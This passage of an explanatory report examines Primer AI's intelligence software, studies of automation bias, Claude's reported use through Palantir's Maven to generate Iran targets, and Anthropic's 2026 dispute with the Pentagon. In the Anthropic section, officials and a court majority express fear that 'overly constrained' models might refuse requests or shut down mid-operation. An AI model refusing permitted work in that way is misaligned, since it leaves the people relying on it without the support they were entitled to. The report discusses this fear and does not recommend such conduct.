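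A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), counted the harmful changes separately. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9.0 percent for the civilians. Those percentages are of all trials, including ones in which the AI was right. The study's statistical model predicts that when the AI was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

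This is good news for Primer because it suggests that military training can protect people against automation bias. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice against the other group's 52 percent, but the gap remained after the study adjusted for this. Both groups appeared to reject correct advice about 45 percent of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials suggests that it includes cases in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer and there was nothing to change.

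A less comforting result is that cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser had supposedly had "extensive testing and training", but in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. In the experiment, however, the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. The cadets were trusting a label, as an analyst might trust the claim that a tool "captures over 99% of errors".

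A truthful label could also lead analysts to miss errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If analysts behave the same way, the fewer errors RAG-V lets through, the less likely they are to catch each one.

Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) carries the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. The study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, or reluctance to rely on the AI's advice, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Explanations of the advice reduced the aversion. The fear that people will approve whatever a machine suggests may therefore be exaggerated, at least when they can see what is at stake. An analyst reading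 a summary of hundreds of reports often can't see the stakes, because nobody has yet decided how to use the summary.

None of these experiments closely resembles an analyst's work with Primer's software. The West Point study, for example, could not test whether people fail to act because a machine did not alert them. That is a serious risk with a tool that determines which documents an analyst sees first.

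### Fifty days of analysis in a few hours

Primer's best-known claim about speed is that it cut 50 days of analysis to hours (Petersen, 2025, *PrimerAI’s Sean Moriarty on Time-Bounded Mandates vs Incremental Reform in AI Adoption*). Moriarty said on the Mitchell Institute podcast that a US regional command was using Primer's software to follow a rebel group in an area where it had few people on the ground. Staff saw that the group was approaching some aid workers and warned the workers to leave. He recalled staff telling him that this had taken hours and that their old methods would have needed "on the order of 50 days".

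The 50 days are therefore an estimate, by users Moriarty did not name, of how long the work would have taken if they had tried it. But the story is a good argument for the software. Nobody would have spent 50 days on the problem, so the realistic alternative was to miss the danger. A mistake would have done little harm, since the aid workers would have moved for nothing. Relying on a few hours of analysis would be much harder to defend if it led to an air strike.

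The saving also limits how much a person can review. Suppose the 1,000 claims in the earlier illustration all come from one large analysis, and an analyst needs 30 seconds to open a citation and check a claim. Checking them all would take more than eight hours. In 50 minutes, the analyst could check 100. If five unsupported claims remained among the 1,000, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 41 percent chance of including even one. An experienced analyst would do better by choosing the claims that looked odd or mattered most, but the subtle errors that Bohannon himself warns are the most dangerous wouldn't look odd.

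Primer replies that its tools make checking faster. Moriarty says the original source is always "one click away", that the software flags disputed claims, and that users should know where they stand "on a spectrum of probability". He is surely right about citations, because without them an analyst might spend ten minutes finding a passage that takes 30 seconds to read. He also says analysts can start their day where they used to end it, which would leave them more time for judgment. Whether they spend that time checking depends on their commanders, who may ask for more reports instead.

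The case for stated uncertainty is weaker. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared people who labelled items with various kinds of AI help against people who had none. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its judgment and confidence did worse than those without help. People who saw its judgment with evidence and reasoning had roughly half the odds of giving the right label compared with those without help. People who saw only the judgment, or who got help that included no judgment, did not do significantly worse. The added detail seems to have made wrong answers more convincing.

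These results cover only the cases in which the AI was wrong, and help from a usually accurate system may still be worth having overall. But they suggest that an analyst should read the source passages before seeing the software's conclusion, whereas Primer's software answers an analyst's question first and attaches the sources.

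## Targeting, and a debate the large AI companies have joined, 2025 to 2026

Whether a tool such as Primer's contributes to a strike depends on how the military chooses its targets.

### From a report to a strike

Suppose an intercepted phone call mentions missiles in a warehouse, and a drone films trucks arriving there at night. Gathering this material is called collection. Analysts then compare the call and the video with maps and older reports, which is called fusion. If they conclude that the warehouse holds missiles, they nominate it as a target and compile a file on its location, its use, the evidence and any civilians nearby. A military lawyer advises whether the building is a lawful military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander then approves or rejects the strike. If it is approved, an aircrew carries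 it out. Soldiers call this targeting process the kill chain. Against a moving target, the whole process may take minutes.

A text-analysis tool could help at every step except the strike itself. It could translate the phone call, find the warehouse's owner in old reports and draft the target file. The lawyer might use it to search for signs of civilians, and the commander might read a one-page summary it produced.

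An error early in the pipeline can be hard to catch later. If the software translates "the families are moving in" as "the families are moving out", the target file will describe a building without civilians. The lawyer and the commander can both review the file carefully and still approve a strike on a shelter, because both rely on the same mistranslated sentence. They would catch the mistake only if somebody went back to the recording.

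### The Maven Smart System and Claude

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines many of these steps in one piece of software. Maven grew beyond drone video and satellite images to take in phone locations, social media analysis, radar and infrared sensors, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. The Army has used Maven to follow battles and help choose potential targets.

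In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, set out plans to make the platform a "program of record", which would give it stable long-term funding. Every regional command already used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029, about three times its original 2024 budget.

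The platform also gave soldiers access to Claude, Anthropic's language model. A 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon had put Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks (German, 2026, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*). When the United States attacked Iran in early 2026, the command in charge used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The figure comes from the Washington Post, whose account of Claude's role relied at least partly on unnamed sources.

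"Generate" could mean that Claude proposed targets from raw intelligence, or that it sorted a list planners had prepared over many years, which would be much less alarming. Scientific American describes Claude as a tool that summarises information for the department but "can't pull a trigger". Claude could fit that description and still have generated targets, because summarising and ranking evidence is a large part of choosing them.

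### Primer's link to Palantir

Primer also reached government customers through Palantir. In September 2023, it announced that Delta would run in FedStart, a Palantir service that hosts other companies' software in an environment the government has already accredited (Primer, 2023). This presumably spared Primer much of the delay and cost that Gourley had complained about to the Chamber of Commerce. The authorisation was for Impact Level 5, a Pentagon standard for sensitive but unclassified data, so it would not by itself let Delta run on classified networks. Primer says that government customers also use its products on classified data.

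Primer's undated sales sheet *Secure, Scalable AI for Government* describes a closer connection, in which a service called Mission Manager lets Primer's software, with government approval, use data and "objects" in Foundry, Palantir's data platform. An object is a record that represents something real, such as a person, a vehicle or a building.

None of this shows that anyone has used Primer's software to choose a target. Neither document mentions targeting or Maven, and organisations use Foundry for many peaceful purposes, such as managing supplies. The 2023 announcement lists "operations planning" and faster "intelligence and decision cycles" among the uses of Primer's products, but that description would fit planning an evacuation as well as targeting.

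Claude's history shows that a general text tool hosted by Palantir can end up being used for targeting within a couple of years. But Claude was part of Maven itself, and neither of Primer's documents suggests that Delta is.

### The case against AI in targeting

In 2018 Google defended Maven by saying that the software only flagged images for people to review. Critics reply that analysis can't be neatly separated from targeting, and Maven's history supports them. Toh and Ayoub report that the military has used capabilities developed under Maven to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine.

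The argument can go too far, since weather forecasts and fuel deliveries also contribute to air strikes. A better test is whether a tool's output serves as evidence for attacking a particular person or place. By this test, a program could be harmless or part of the targeting pipeline depending on what an analyst asks it. The feed of Russian orders in Primer's 2022 radio demonstration came close to meeting the test.

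Toh and Ayoub also warn that errors can cascade until a system marks civilians as targets and misses real threats. Their main example is Gaza, where inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about militants informed Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians. Israel has its own software and rules, so the example shows that the danger is real but not how common such errors are in American operations.

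Kane and Chaudhry cite a test called HalluLens, in which leading language models gave made-up answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. This figure is less relevant than it looks because the test dates from 2025 and has models answer from memory, whereas a military system would normally supply the documents. A better measure would be how often a model misreads the intelligence it receives.

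Another worry is that human approval becomes a formality. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can work at once. Seven people working around the clock could review a thousand targets at ten minutes each, and 167 people could do it at four hours each. Judging whether the review was serious therefore requires knowing how many reviewers there were and how long they spent on each target. The experiments on automation bias don't settle this either, because they found that training and visible stakes can make people more careful.

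The pace of targeting is likely to increase. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that would suggest targets almost instantly. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Maven that puts the system's capacity at 5,000 targets in a day.

Secrecy makes these worries harder to resolve. The military's inventories of its AI systems are secret, and Toh and Ayoub say that even Congress often lacks basic information about which systems the Pentagon is adopting and whether they work. Because companies own much of the software, the Pentagon may not have the data it needs to monitor performance. It has also sharply cut its offices for testing weapons and assessing risks to civilians.

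Kane and Chaudhry, who want the military to adopt AI widely, have a related complaint about a January 2026 strategy that requires the Pentagon to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. This leaves little time to find out how each model fails, and they argue that soldiers will stop trusting and using tools that nobody has properly evaluated. Their argument may persuade officials who are unmoved by the other arguments, because it is about military effectiveness.

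### The replies on speed, precision and law

Defenders of the technology say that whoever acts faster has an advantage, and that a military with that advantage may not have to fight. Trae Stephens, a cofounder of Anduril, which sells weapons, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that responsible investment in defense technology helps to "deter unnecessary wars".

The Iran campaign complicates the argument for speed. Kane and Chaudhry cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If Maven can produce 5,000 targets in a day, a shortage of targets probably isn't limiting the military, and staff could spend more time checking each one. Speed still matters a great deal against a missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but that doesn't justify hurrying over fixed targets such as warehouses.

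Another reply is that AI makes strikes more precise, so that fewer civilians die. This is plausible, because a tired analyst may misread drone footage more often than software does. Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence official, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had "really earned its place". But recognising an object correctly is only part of precision, since a strike can hit the intended building and still kill the wrong people. Toh and Ayoub say that many claims about the technology's effectiveness remain untested.

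Damchik was much less impressed with AI in Primer's line of work. He said AI had repeatedly fallen short of its promises in automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). He thought AI could help with research and searching data but could not replace an analyst's judgment, a view close to Primer's own "always human" principle. He did not discuss Primer's products.

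Officials also point out that existing law still applies. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, told the Bulletin that the task was to ensure "that the laws of armed conflict are still applied". Those laws require commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters whatever software they use, and a commander can't pass the blame to a program. This is an important protection, but enforcing it requires people who can investigate when a strike goes wrong, which becomes harder if a military cuts its civilian-harm staff while it speeds up targeting.

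### Anthropic's two limits

The most important argument of 2026 was over which uses of its technology a company may forbid in a Pentagon contract. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused.

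President Trump then ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that the contract at stake was worth up to $200 million. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company, and in March formally declared it a supply-chain risk. *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reported that the military meanwhile kept using Claude in Iran.

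Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to rank targets as long as people made the final decision. Its limits would not have satisfied many of the Google protesters of 2018, who wanted no part in warfare technology. Anthropic presented itself as committed to national security work, and its position was closer to Primer's than to the protesters'.

The Pentagon's best argument was that the two prohibitions had large gray areas and that the military could not negotiate over each use, as an official told Axios (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). The official has a point, because it is not obvious whether a drone counts as fully autonomous if it loses radio contact and continues towards a target that a person chose. The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse a request in the middle of an operation.

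Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Allowing "any lawful use" is a problem because the law permits a lot. Agencies can buy Americans' location data from commercial brokers, and Nolan reports that legal experts think agencies may lawfully feed it to AI systems, which would amount to mass surveillance in practice. Congress could close this gap, and it would be better for elected representatives to do so than for a software company. Until they do, a company that declines to help is using the same freedom to refuse a sale that any other seller has.

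The Pentagon is likewise free to buy from another company, but punishing a company that refuses is harder to justify. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco wrote that the military should have wide latitude to choose its suppliers but had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). She struck down one of two designations and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

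An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause operations to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree.

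The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in September that all of the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, though he had a strong interest in saying so. By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

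### Google returns to classified work

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of companies cleared to supply leading AI models to its most classified networks from one to eight. Google had agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on those networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal after it leaked, and a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, told Nolan that the total had reached about a thousand. That is roughly a quarter of the number who signed in 2018. Google told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

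The contract says that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording, though similar to Anthropic's position, does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, said that Google must also remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses the government wants. Alex Turner, a DeepMind scientist who had spent two months trying to stop the deal, wrote that Google "can't veto usage". To Bullock, OpenAI's contract seemed to include at least some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of the contract.

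The protest may have been smaller for reasons other than staff coming to agree with the Pentagon. A former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google had since shut down many of the internal mailing lists where staff organised, and that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power. The DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues had not heard of the contract. Google could also cite what happened to Anthropic, and the fact that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms.

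Gourley's complaint in 2022 that technology companies would not serve the military had therefore lost most of its force. Primer's willingness to do defense work no longer sets it apart, and what a supplier permits in its contract now matters more than whether it works for the Pentagon. Law, Primer's product chief, wrote in a 2024 blog post that AI was not ready to make decisions about lethal force, which is close to Anthropic's reason for refusing autonomous weapons, but the post does not bind Primer's customers. Even a contract term might give Primer little control, because the Pentagon replaced Claude, the model it had relied on most, within about seven months, and a small supplier of text-analysis software would probably be easier to replace.
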